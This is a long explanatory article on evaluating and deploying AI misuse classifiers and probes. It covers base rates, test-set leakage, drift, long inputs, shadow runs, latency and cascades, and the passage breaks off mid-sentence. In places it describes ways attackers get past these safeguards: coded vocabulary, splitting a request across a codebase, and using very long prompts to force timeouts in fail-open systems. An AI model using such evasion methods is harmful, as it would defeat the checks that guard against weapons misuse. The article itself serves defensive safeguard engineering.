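# From research prototype to production: what misuse safeguards for AI need to survive live use

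## What a misuse safeguard is and what a research paper measures

A misuse safeguard is a system around or inside an AI model meant to stop people from using the model for harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Preventing misuse is hard because many of a capable model's abilities are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, an engineer can use a model to find a security flaw and repair it, but a thief can use the same model to find and exploit that flaw.

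Many safeguards begin as prototypes, which researchers have built and tested but which do not yet act on real users' requests. A prototype can do well in a published paper and then fail, or need rebuilding, when it is used on live traffic. This is partly because of what the papers measure.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest place for a safeguard is the model's own training, where developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. Trained refusals work better against plain requests than against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests about computer attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one attempt in twelve for another layer to stop. *Building Production-Ready Probes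 For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), also argues for separate monitoring, on the grounds that current training methods are not robust enough.

An input check reads the request before the model answers, so a blocked request needs no further computing. It can miss a request whose wording hides its purpose. An output check reads the answer, and can do so while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output check estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set level. The input check also blocks requests that try to set up a code between user and model, because an output check that sees only the answer may not recognise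 harmful text written in code. A developer can also use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of the model it protects while that model runs.

Other safeguards act on the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings, termination in severe cases, and defences against fraudulent account creation. OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

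The last place for a safeguard is in the review of logs after the fact. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign in which no single message looks wrong. This review comes too late to stop the exchange it examines, but it can lead to action against the account or to a better filter.

Developers usually combine several of these, and one test by Sharma and colleagues suggests what each layer adds. They ran a sample of the prompts that hired attackers had used against their system on different set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the same kind of model with safety training. Adding an input check cut this to 2%, and using both input and output checks cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had already changed the meaning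 of their questions to get past the checks, so the test understates how vulnerable an unguarded model is to a direct request.

### How to count a classifier's mistakes

Most of the checks above use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a request or response is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an exchange (a request and its response). Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms.

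Every decision then falls into one of four boxes. The counts below are for an imaginary test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful exchange** | True positive: 900 | False negative: 100 |
| **Harmless exchange** | False positive: 50 | True negative: 950 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 900 of 950, or about 95%.

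The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, which in this test set is 50%. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, which here is 950 of 2,000, or 47.5%. When almost all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate, so the two are easy to confuse.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they do not change with the mix of harmful and harmless exchanges. Precision uses both rows and falls as harmful exchanges become rarer. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, gives a formula for this relationship. The 95% precision in the table comes from a test set that is half harmful, and it would be lower on ordinary traffic, where harmful exchanges are rarer.

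### What a typical paper reports

A typical evaluation uses a fixed collection of labelled examples. Researchers choose a threshold on one part, run the classifier on another, and publish the recall and the false-positive rate. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety classifiers, uses those two measures plus the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and describes this choice as following the existing literature. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), papers on safety classifiers commonly report accuracy or F1 on single prompts and responses. That paper avoids F1 because the score changes with the proportion of harmful examples, which a benchmark's designers choose.

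*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the company Reflection AI, is a fairly thorough example. The team trained an activation probe to recognise people using a model for computer attacks. Their main test set held 6,282 conversations, of which 2,828 (45%) contained something harmful. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless conversations. On the test set, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations.

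The same paper gives evidence that a classifier's recall and false-positive rate depend on the examples used to measure them. With its settings unchanged, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, about a tenth of the rate on the main test set, whose harmless conversations were deliberately difficult. Recall also changed when the probe was tested on 1,000 isolated harmful requests, unlike the long conversations in its training data. It caught 78.7% of them.

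Collections of ordinary chat show the same effect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the researchers set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who had planned for a 1% false-positive rate would have had two to three and a half times as many false alarms as expected, with no attacker and no change to the software.

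### What the paper leaves out

Delay and computing use are the omissions that reviewers mention most. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of safeguards against jailbreaks, found that evaluations concentrate on how many attacks a defence stops and often overlook the computing it needs and the harmless requests it blocks. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that one family of methods, which compares requests by their numerical representations, has not been evaluated for delay. Alfano and colleagues, however, measured both the delay and the loss of output when their probe ran beside a working model.

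Benchmarks also don't reflect the real base rate of misuse. As Pramod and colleagues put it, misuse is rare in the real world "but not in a benchmark designed to study it". Researchers have a good reason to include many harmful examples, because they need them to estimate recall. But a test set that is 45% harmful doesn't indicate what share of a day's flagged exchanges a reviewer will find to be harmful.

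A fixed test set also measures a safeguard at only one point in time. Later, users take up new kinds of work, developers replace the underlying model, and people invent new jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular reassessments because safeguards that were sufficient at launch may not stay sufficient.

The attacks in a test set cannot adapt to the defence. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker and estimated that their probe cut the rate of successful, undetected attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. They point out that the attacker had worked against the model without the probe and had received no feedback from it. The result is good evidence that the probe recognises attacks of a known kind, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who notices the block and tries something else. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026),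 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, treat it as normal for adversaries to find ways around defences that used to work.

Finally, papers tend to leave out the people and the surrounding software. Somebody has to write the policy that the classifier enforces, read the flagged exchanges, answer the customer whose work has stopped, and repair the system when it breaks. Anthropic's safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence as well as engineers. The software can fail even when the classifier is right. In one case during the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier correctly flagged harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 further tokens reach the user. The report of this case at first looked like a complete defeat of the defence. An offline test of the classifier's scores would not have caught the error.

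Other security research that uses machine learning has similar problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. The reviewers also surveyed authors from 13 of the papers. Of those who answered, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is common in the field, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a detector without accounting for how rare its target is.

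### What a prototype is for

A prototype is meant to show that a method can work at all, and researchers often do that best by setting other requirements aside at first. It would therefore be unfair to fault a prototype for all of these omissions.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether prototype classifiers could withstand a determined search for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field. They invited 405 people to take part in red teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure and improve it) and offered up to $15,000 for success. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. The task was to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found a single method that worked on all ten.

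The prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The researchers called this rate impractically high, but they had chosen to favour robustness, and they learned from the experiment whether a system this strict could withstand its attackers. If it had failed, there would have been little point in making it cheaper to run and more lenient.

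The second question, whether the method could be made practical, took longer to answer. An updated version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing cost by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's public account of the work, described the additional cost as minimal. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that these two increases had limited the system's viability in deployment, and they presented a successor that flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

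### An invented service, and two older precedents

Suppose that a company runs a general-purpose AI assistant that handles 10 million exchanges a day. One exchange in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. The company's researchers have built a prototype classifier that has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on their test set. Those would be respectable results in a paper. The example is generous in assuming that the company knows its base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against scams, points out that real operators rarely know theirs with any precision.

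Spam and fraud detection are useful precedents for running a filter at scale. For decades, email providers and payment companies have run classifiers over enormous volumes of mostly legitimate activity, against opponents who change their methods when a filter starts to catch them. Fraud is also rare among payments, which makes it a closer match than spam, which makes up a large share of all email. The precedents are less useful for deciding how many misses an AI developer can accept. A spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds, and a bank can often refund a fraudulent payment, so these operators can tolerate a small, steady number of misses and learn from the complaints that follow. Someone who has obtained help with a weapon will not complain, and nobody can take the help back.

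## Testing a prototype on real traffic before it blocks anyone

The invented company has a prototype with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on its own test set. Before the classifier blocks anyone, the company needs to find out whether those figures hold for requests its researchers did not collect. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort. The company can first build harder test sets, then run the classifier silently on live traffic, and only then let it act on a small share of users.

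### Test sets that differ from the training data

Researchers often pool prompts from several datasets, then split them at random into training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for activation probes, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary questions. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so identifying a prompt's dataset was often enough to classify it.

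On shuffled data, a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 4 to 88 in 1,000. Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

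Malware researchers had run into the same problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a test in which the harmless Android apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. The address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the researchers took the malware from Google's store as well, one classifier's recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

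Kramár and colleagues built activation probes for Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with computer attacks, and deliberately tested them on harmless prompts that differed from those used in development. The harmless prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for testing came from another. The prompts used to set the threshold had nothing to do with coding, whereas the harmless prompts in the final test were all about coding.

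They also looked for requests that appeared in both training and test data, and removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained a request from the short training examples. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found that leaking 20% of a test set into the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in each. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

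Test data can also leak through the researchers' own choices. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied safety routers, which send each request to one of several models. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and some pick that model by looking at the test results. The study compared 44 models and kept whole categories of harm out of training. The model picked using the test results produced harmful output on none of the test requests, while the model picked using only the training categories, as an operator would have to do, produced it on 11.3% of them. When the data was split randomly, the gap was only about 3 percentage points. Although the study tested routers rather than blocking classifiers, a team that tries many classifiers and reports the one with the best test score makes the same mistake, and the mistake is larger when the live requests are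 unfamiliar.

The two main deployment papers mostly avoid using test data to make design choices. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and chose among the results without using the test set. Anthropic, however, used test data in one offline comparison to decide how to weight a probe against a separate classifier. Equal weights worked almost as well, so using test data probably inflated the result very little.

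### Splitting the data by date

A shuffled test set also lets a classifier train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Two well-known malware classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 on apps shuffled across all three years, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. Malware comes in families of close variants, and shuffling puts a variant of almost every test item into the training data, but in real use the training data has no variants of a new family.

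The same experiment shows that an unrealistically high share of malware can hide this decline. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, the two classifiers still scored 0.94 and 0.96 with the dates in order, but a classifier that flagged every app there would score about 0.95.

Jailbreaks change in a similar way. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The prompts were single messages written by people, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The detector's decline therefore came from ordinary change in the jailbreaks people were sharing, and attackers who were probing it might have caused a faster decline.

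For the invented company, a fair test would be to train on January to June, set the threshold on July, and report August, September and October separately. An average over the three months could hide the fact that the classifier was already failing by October. Retrained classifiers need this test too, because *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that they may not stay consistent over time.

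The harmful and harmless examples should also cover the same months. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that a classifier may otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. An AI developer could easily make this mistake by combining this year's red-teaming attempts with a public collection of chats from 2023. Kramár and colleagues describe splitting their data by product and type of request, not by date, so their results provide little evidence of how quickly the probes would go out of date.

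### Harmless requests that look harmful

Most ordinary traffic is easy to classify. Recipe requests, for example, rarely use the vocabulary of a computer attack. A classifier can therefore have a low false-positive rate on random traffic but a high one among security professionals. Test sets need "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect them. One example is a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in web software, and others are requests to review code for vulnerabilities.

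The probe that the team selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of the short hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.09% of the hard negatives. Testing only on ordinary traffic would have favored the language model, even though the probe would have suited a customer in the security business better. When the team chose its threshold, it was willing to accept more false alarms on hard negatives than on ordinary prompts.

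Similarly, in Anthropic's work on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its separate classifiers did. Measuring the false-positive rate for each group of legitimate users would reveal such differences, but it would require collecting examples from every group.

### Long inputs and long conversations

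Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several software projects. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000. They made the long attacks by adding public code to short harmful requests, placing each request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. They made the harmless long prompts the same way, using ordinary coding questions.

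The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose that each token in a harmful passage scores +4, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. A prompt with 100 harmful and 100 harmless tokens averages +1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they barely affect the average, which is −0.9994, and the probe does not flag the prompt.

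An attention probe takes a weighted average, in which the tokens that the probe has learned to consider important count for more:

score = (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

Giving harmful tokens more weight helps, but not enough. Even if each harmful token in the example has 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage makes up only about 1% of the total weight in the long prompt, and the score is about −0.95.

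The team's selected probe computes this weighted average over a sliding window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result from the whole prompt. Some window will fall entirely within the harmful passage and score +4, however much code surrounds the passage.

A more extreme design, called MultiMax, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of learned weights. It has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.02% for a 200-token prompt and about 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

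The results follow this pattern:

| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Flagged long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear) | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling window of ten tokens (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention in training, highest token in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

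On short attacks, the first four probes are within about five percentage points of one another. A team that tested only short prompts could have launched the attention probe and missed seven out of eight attacks inside a large block of code. When Kramár and colleagues compared their designs on 12 public datasets where the training and test examples were of the same kind, the attention probe was among the best.

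The third row shows that the attention probe could learn to handle long prompts, but training it on them cost 22 times as much, largely because the data didn't fit in the machines' memory. The rolling-window probe did almost as well when trained only on short examples, which mattered to a team that wanted to try many designs.

The selected probe missed fewer long attacks than short ones, but that does not mean length makes attacks easier to find, because the long prompts used a different set of harmful requests. The long prompts were also synthetic and kept each request in one piece, while a real attacker might split it up. Anthropic's red-teamers did this by scattering a request among functions in a codebase and asking the model to put it back together. A ten-token window over any one of those pieces might contain nothing suspicious.

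The selected probe had more trouble with long conversations than with long documents. It missed 26.25% of synthetic attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind. The probe also flagged 11.48% of harmless conversations about security.

Some classifiers cannot process a long input in full, so they cut off the end without warning. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of the vulnerable functions in one collection of code were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit for smaller models. A test on truncated inputs may therefore score the classifier on text that no longer contains the problem. When Anthropic compared its probes with other classifiers, it cut its recorded jailbreaks to at most 20,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how the probes would perform on a million tokens.

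### Shadow deployment

A test set contains only what the team thought to include, however carefully they build it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a similar point about network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They observed that researchers had published many machine-learning systems for detecting intrusions but operators used very few. One of their explanations was that real network traffic varies far more than people expect. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends deploying a system, where ethics and privacy allow, to find problems that don't appear in a laboratory.

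Shadow deployment means running a safeguard on live traffic without acting on its decisions, so users get the usual answers. The classifier scores each exchange as it would in normal use, and the system logs the score, the decision and the time taken. Reviewers can then read a sample of the flagged exchanges, if the service's privacy rules permit.

Anthropic ran its newer system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Its first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more computing power. For planning, the 0.05% figure indicates how many requests the system would refuse, and the 5.5% figure indicates how much computing the classifier would need.

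The improvement over the earlier system's 0.38% is large, but the comparison is inexact because the traffic and the protected model had changed. The month of the shadow run also included the winter holidays, when people may use a chatbot differently.

Anthropic's results also show why a public dataset is a poor substitute for this step. The company set two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. These lower rates were welcome, but the monitors in the last section raised more false alarms than planned on another public collection. Sommer and Paxson's warning applies in both cases, and a developer cannot tell in advance whether the rate will be higher or lower than planned.

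Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in Gemini, but they give no flag rate from live traffic. The closest figures, 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 1.23% on long ones, come from test sets. The paper is therefore strong evidence about which designs fail on long inputs, but we can't infer much from it about what Gemini's users experienced.

You can learn almost nothing about recall from shadow deployment. Suppose a service has 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A prototype with a 1% false-positive rate would flag an average of 99,999 harmless exchanges a day. Catching 95 of the harmful ones would raise the total only to 100,094, and ordinary day-to-day variation would hide the difference.

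Evidence about recall has to come from attacks whose correct label the developer already knows, because misses are too rare to find by reading the exchanges that the classifier let through. If the prototype misses five harmful exchanges a day, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged ones to find each miss. Anthropic got its evidence from red teaming, in which people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system.

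A shadow run also doesn't show how people respond to refusals. Nobody receives one, so nobody complains, rewords the request or moves to a competitor. Attackers learn nothing about the classifier and have no reason to change their methods. The flag rate may also shift once the system starts to block. It may fall because some users stop at the first refusal, when in the shadow run they might have continued a flagged conversation for ten more turns. It may rise because other users try again several times after a refusal.

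### Release to a small share of users

A small release is the first test of the block itself. Suppose the invented company turns the classifier on for 1% of its users, who have about 100,000 exchanges a day. The prototype will interrupt about 1,000 of those exchanges. The company can compare how many of these users contact support, rephrase and continue, or leave with the figures for the other 99%. It can also check that the software stops an answer when the classifier flags it. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming exercise found a case where the software failed to do this, which a shadow run could not have exposed.

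The company should choose the 1% by account and keep the same accounts throughout. If it applied the classifier to a random 1% of requests, an attacker could resend the same request and would almost certainly get through. Kramár and colleagues raise this concern about any safeguard that makes random decisions. Choosing by account does not fully solve the problem, since one person can open several accounts.

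If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the small group will produce about one harmful exchange a day. The company would need more than three months to see 100 of them, so this stage is even less informative about recall than the shadow run. It is best to keep the stage short and to decide beforehand how many complaints or failures would make the company switch the classifier off.

A staged release that starts with 1% of users also leaves the other 99% without the new safeguard. That may be acceptable when an older safeguard is still running or when the model is not very capable. If a new model could give serious help with a weapon, the company should instead limit access to the model and apply the safeguard to everyone who gets it.

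### What must be known before a safeguard may block

The company should be able to answer the following before it turns the classifier on for everyone:

- What share of the service's own traffic does the classifier flag, over at least several weeks and with the current version of the protected model?
- When reviewers read a sample of those flags, how many are harmful? Which legitimate users account for the others?
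- What is the recall on attacks from sources and months that played no part in training? A single average is not enough here, because a good result on short prompts can hide a 99% miss rate on long ones.
- How often does the classifier flag the longest harmless inputs, and what does the software do with an input too long for the classifier to read?
- Can the system handle the busiest hour of the week?
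- Did the block work every time in the small release, and how did people respond to it?
- Who can switch the classifier off, and how long does that take?
- Which of these figures are still guesses, and who has agreed to launch without them?

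## Fitting the check into the time and computing available

A classifier that does well in every test before launch can still be too slow or too expensive for daily use. The invented company handles 10 million exchanges a day, an average of about 116 a second. It has to decide when each check runs, what happens if a check runs late, and how much computing to use on traffic that is almost all harmless.

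### Where the delay arises

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and most chat services stream it, showing the words as the model produces them. Users notice the wait for the first word and any pause after it.

One option is to check the request before the model starts. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, explains in its documentation that the total time is then the check's time plus the model's time. A 300-millisecond check therefore delays the first word of every response by 300 milliseconds. Blocked requests never reach the model, but this saves little computing if the check blocks only 1% of requests.

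The check can also run at the same time as the model, while the service holds back the answer until the check finishes. The user then waits for whichever is slower. If the model needs 500 milliseconds to produce its first word, a 300-millisecond check adds no noticeable delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a separate classifier much smaller than the protected model therefore need not delay the first word. One of their methods might delay it, because the protected model has to process a question added to the end of the prompt.

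Checking the answer is harder to fit in. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes two ways to do it. By default, the service holds each chunk of text until it passes the check, which slows the stream. In the other mode, the service sends each chunk at once and checks it in the background, which adds no delay, but users may see inappropriate text before the check catches it.

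Smaller chunks allow an answer to be stopped sooner but may need more checks, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a product that connects applications to Amazon's checks. The average answer in a sample of Claude.ai traffic was 607 tokens long. An answer of that length needs 13 checks if the chunks are 50 tokens long and 61 if they are ten.

A service can clear text from the screen, but it cannot take back what a user has already read, and a program that receives the answer directly keeps every token. Anthropic estimated how often harmful text would escape this way from its 2025 system, which checks the answer at every token. The researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output check had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the check's score passed the threshold. A language model judged the visible part already harmful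 in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system did not block at all. A background check would probably let more through, because the model keeps writing while the check runs. At 50 tokens a second, a one-second check lets out another 50 tokens.

The safest choice is to hold the whole answer until every check has finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to the company's guardrail software, describes this as the default and recommends it where assurance matters most. But at 50 tokens a second, a 607-token answer takes about 12 seconds to write, during which the user would see nothing.

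A service can instead show the answer and check it afterwards. Microsoft, for example, monitors its Azure OpenAI service for signs of misuse in addition to filtering content. Checking this late may be enough for a scam that takes hundreds of messages, but it is a poor defence when one answer could do serious damage.

The choice is easier for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of calls. Often nobody is watching the output appear, and it may be a command that other software will run. Holding the command until the check finishes adds some delay, but running it first could cause irreversible harm.

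### When a check runs late

Suppose that 99% of the company's checks take 50 milliseconds, while 1% get stuck in a queue and take several seconds. A person chatting with the assistant would meet a slow check about once in 100 messages. An agent that makes 50 calls in a row would meet one much more often:

chance of at least one slow check = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

About 39% of such tasks would include a slow check. To bring this below 5%, the company would have to cut the share of slow checks to 0.1%. The calculation assumes that slow checks occur independently. In practice they probably cluster at busy times, so fewer tasks would be affected, but some would be delayed repeatedly.

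Most operators set a time limit, so they also need a rule for when a check exceeds it. They can let the request through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation for software that sits between applications and AI models, gives an example that sets the limit at 2,000 milliseconds and turns off failing open for both requests and answers.

Failing closed can be very disruptive for agents. If the slowest 1% of checks all exceed the limit, a service that blocks those calls will interrupt 39% of 50-call tasks. Retrying each timed-out check once would reduce this to about 0.5%, provided the retry isn't delayed for the same reason.

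Failing open does little harm by comparison if attackers cannot influence which checks time out. In that case, a 1% timeout rate leaves 100,000 exchanges a day unchecked, of which one on average is harmful. The company's prototype already misses five harmful exchanges a day. But attackers probably can influence which checks time out, since a very long prompt usually takes longer to check.

Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve, an automated system that improves programs by trial and error, to search for better jailbreaks. It sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted missing responses as successful attacks. The team changed the scoring to count these as failed attacks. A live service has the same flaw if it fails open, letting requests through when the check doesn't finish, and someone trying to get past the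 safeguard could find it too.

A reasonable compromise is to fail closed for very long inputs and for models that could give serious help with a weapon, and to fail open otherwise. The company can save each unchecked exchange and check it later. It also needs a plan for when the classifier breaks down completely, because failing closed would then shut down the whole service.

### From two classifiers to one

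Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how it reduced the computing its Constitutional Classifiers need. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model uses to generate their training examples.

Anthropic built the first prototype's input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, so the system needed a lot of computing power. For the 2025 version, it switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanded the list of harmless content and reset the thresholds.

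Refusals fell from 44% of traffic to an extra 0.38 percentage points partly because the team narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. When it applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, which also included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%.

The 23.7% increase in computing is estimated from Anthropic's public prices. The team sampled 1,000 exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output, and compared the price of running the classifiers with the price of running the model. About 97% of the text the classifiers read was therefore input. The estimate does not include delay. The team also assumed that the output classifier reads each complete answer once, although in use it checks the answer as the model writes it.

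Attackers could exploit separate checks on requests and answers. For example, they could tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", an instruction that the output classifier never received. In the system it described in 2026, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It processes the request first, then checks each batch of the answer in the context of the request as the model produces it. The system stores the classifier's computations on the request so that it does not have to repeat them for every batch.

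Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the new design about half as often per attempt as they did with separate checks. But the new design used about 50% more computing, because it checked answers with a classifier the size of Haiku instead of a smaller model.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

The next step was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a costlier one. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple formula for its cost:

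total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage sends on. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total. The first stage in Anthropic's cascade cost about a third as much as the second, and it sent on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77%.

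The reported savings don't match this sum exactly. The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage classifier would have cut computing by a factor of three without any cascade. The cascade itself therefore saved a factor of 1.8, which means it used about 0.56 of the computing needed without it, so 0.43 is only a rough guide.

A cascade also makes false alarms less serious. If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the company runs a second check instead of refusing the user right away. The first stage can therefore flag far more traffic than a classifier that blocks people directly.

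However, the second stage never checks what the first stage lets through. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone, because the two classifiers made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false alarms. They warn that this result on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers, who need only find prompts that the weaker first stage classifies as harmless.

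A cascade is slower for the exchanges it escalates, because the second stage takes extra time. In chat, this delays one message in ten. If escalation were random, an agent making 50 calls would almost certainly have at least one escalated (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is about 99.5%). In practice, an agent working for a biologist might have most of its calls escalated, while one booking travel might have none.

The company must also have enough computing capacity for a sudden rise in suspicious traffic. With 10% of exchanges escalated, its second stage handles about 12 exchanges a second on average. If a disease outbreak in the news doubled questions about viruses, the second stage's queue could grow and its checks could start to time out, even if total traffic hardly changed.

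### Using the protected model's own computations

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cascade's cost, Anthropic looked for a cheaper one and chose an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model computes them anyway, so a probe only has to combine them. The probe that Anthropic used takes the activations from all layers, x₁, x₂ and so on, and calculates a score for each token t:

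zₜ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The second line turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50%, +3 gives about 95% and −3 gives about 5%.

A probe takes very little computing. The researchers estimated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

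Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one false spike could stop a harmless answer. During training, the team therefore averaged each score with the 15 before it:

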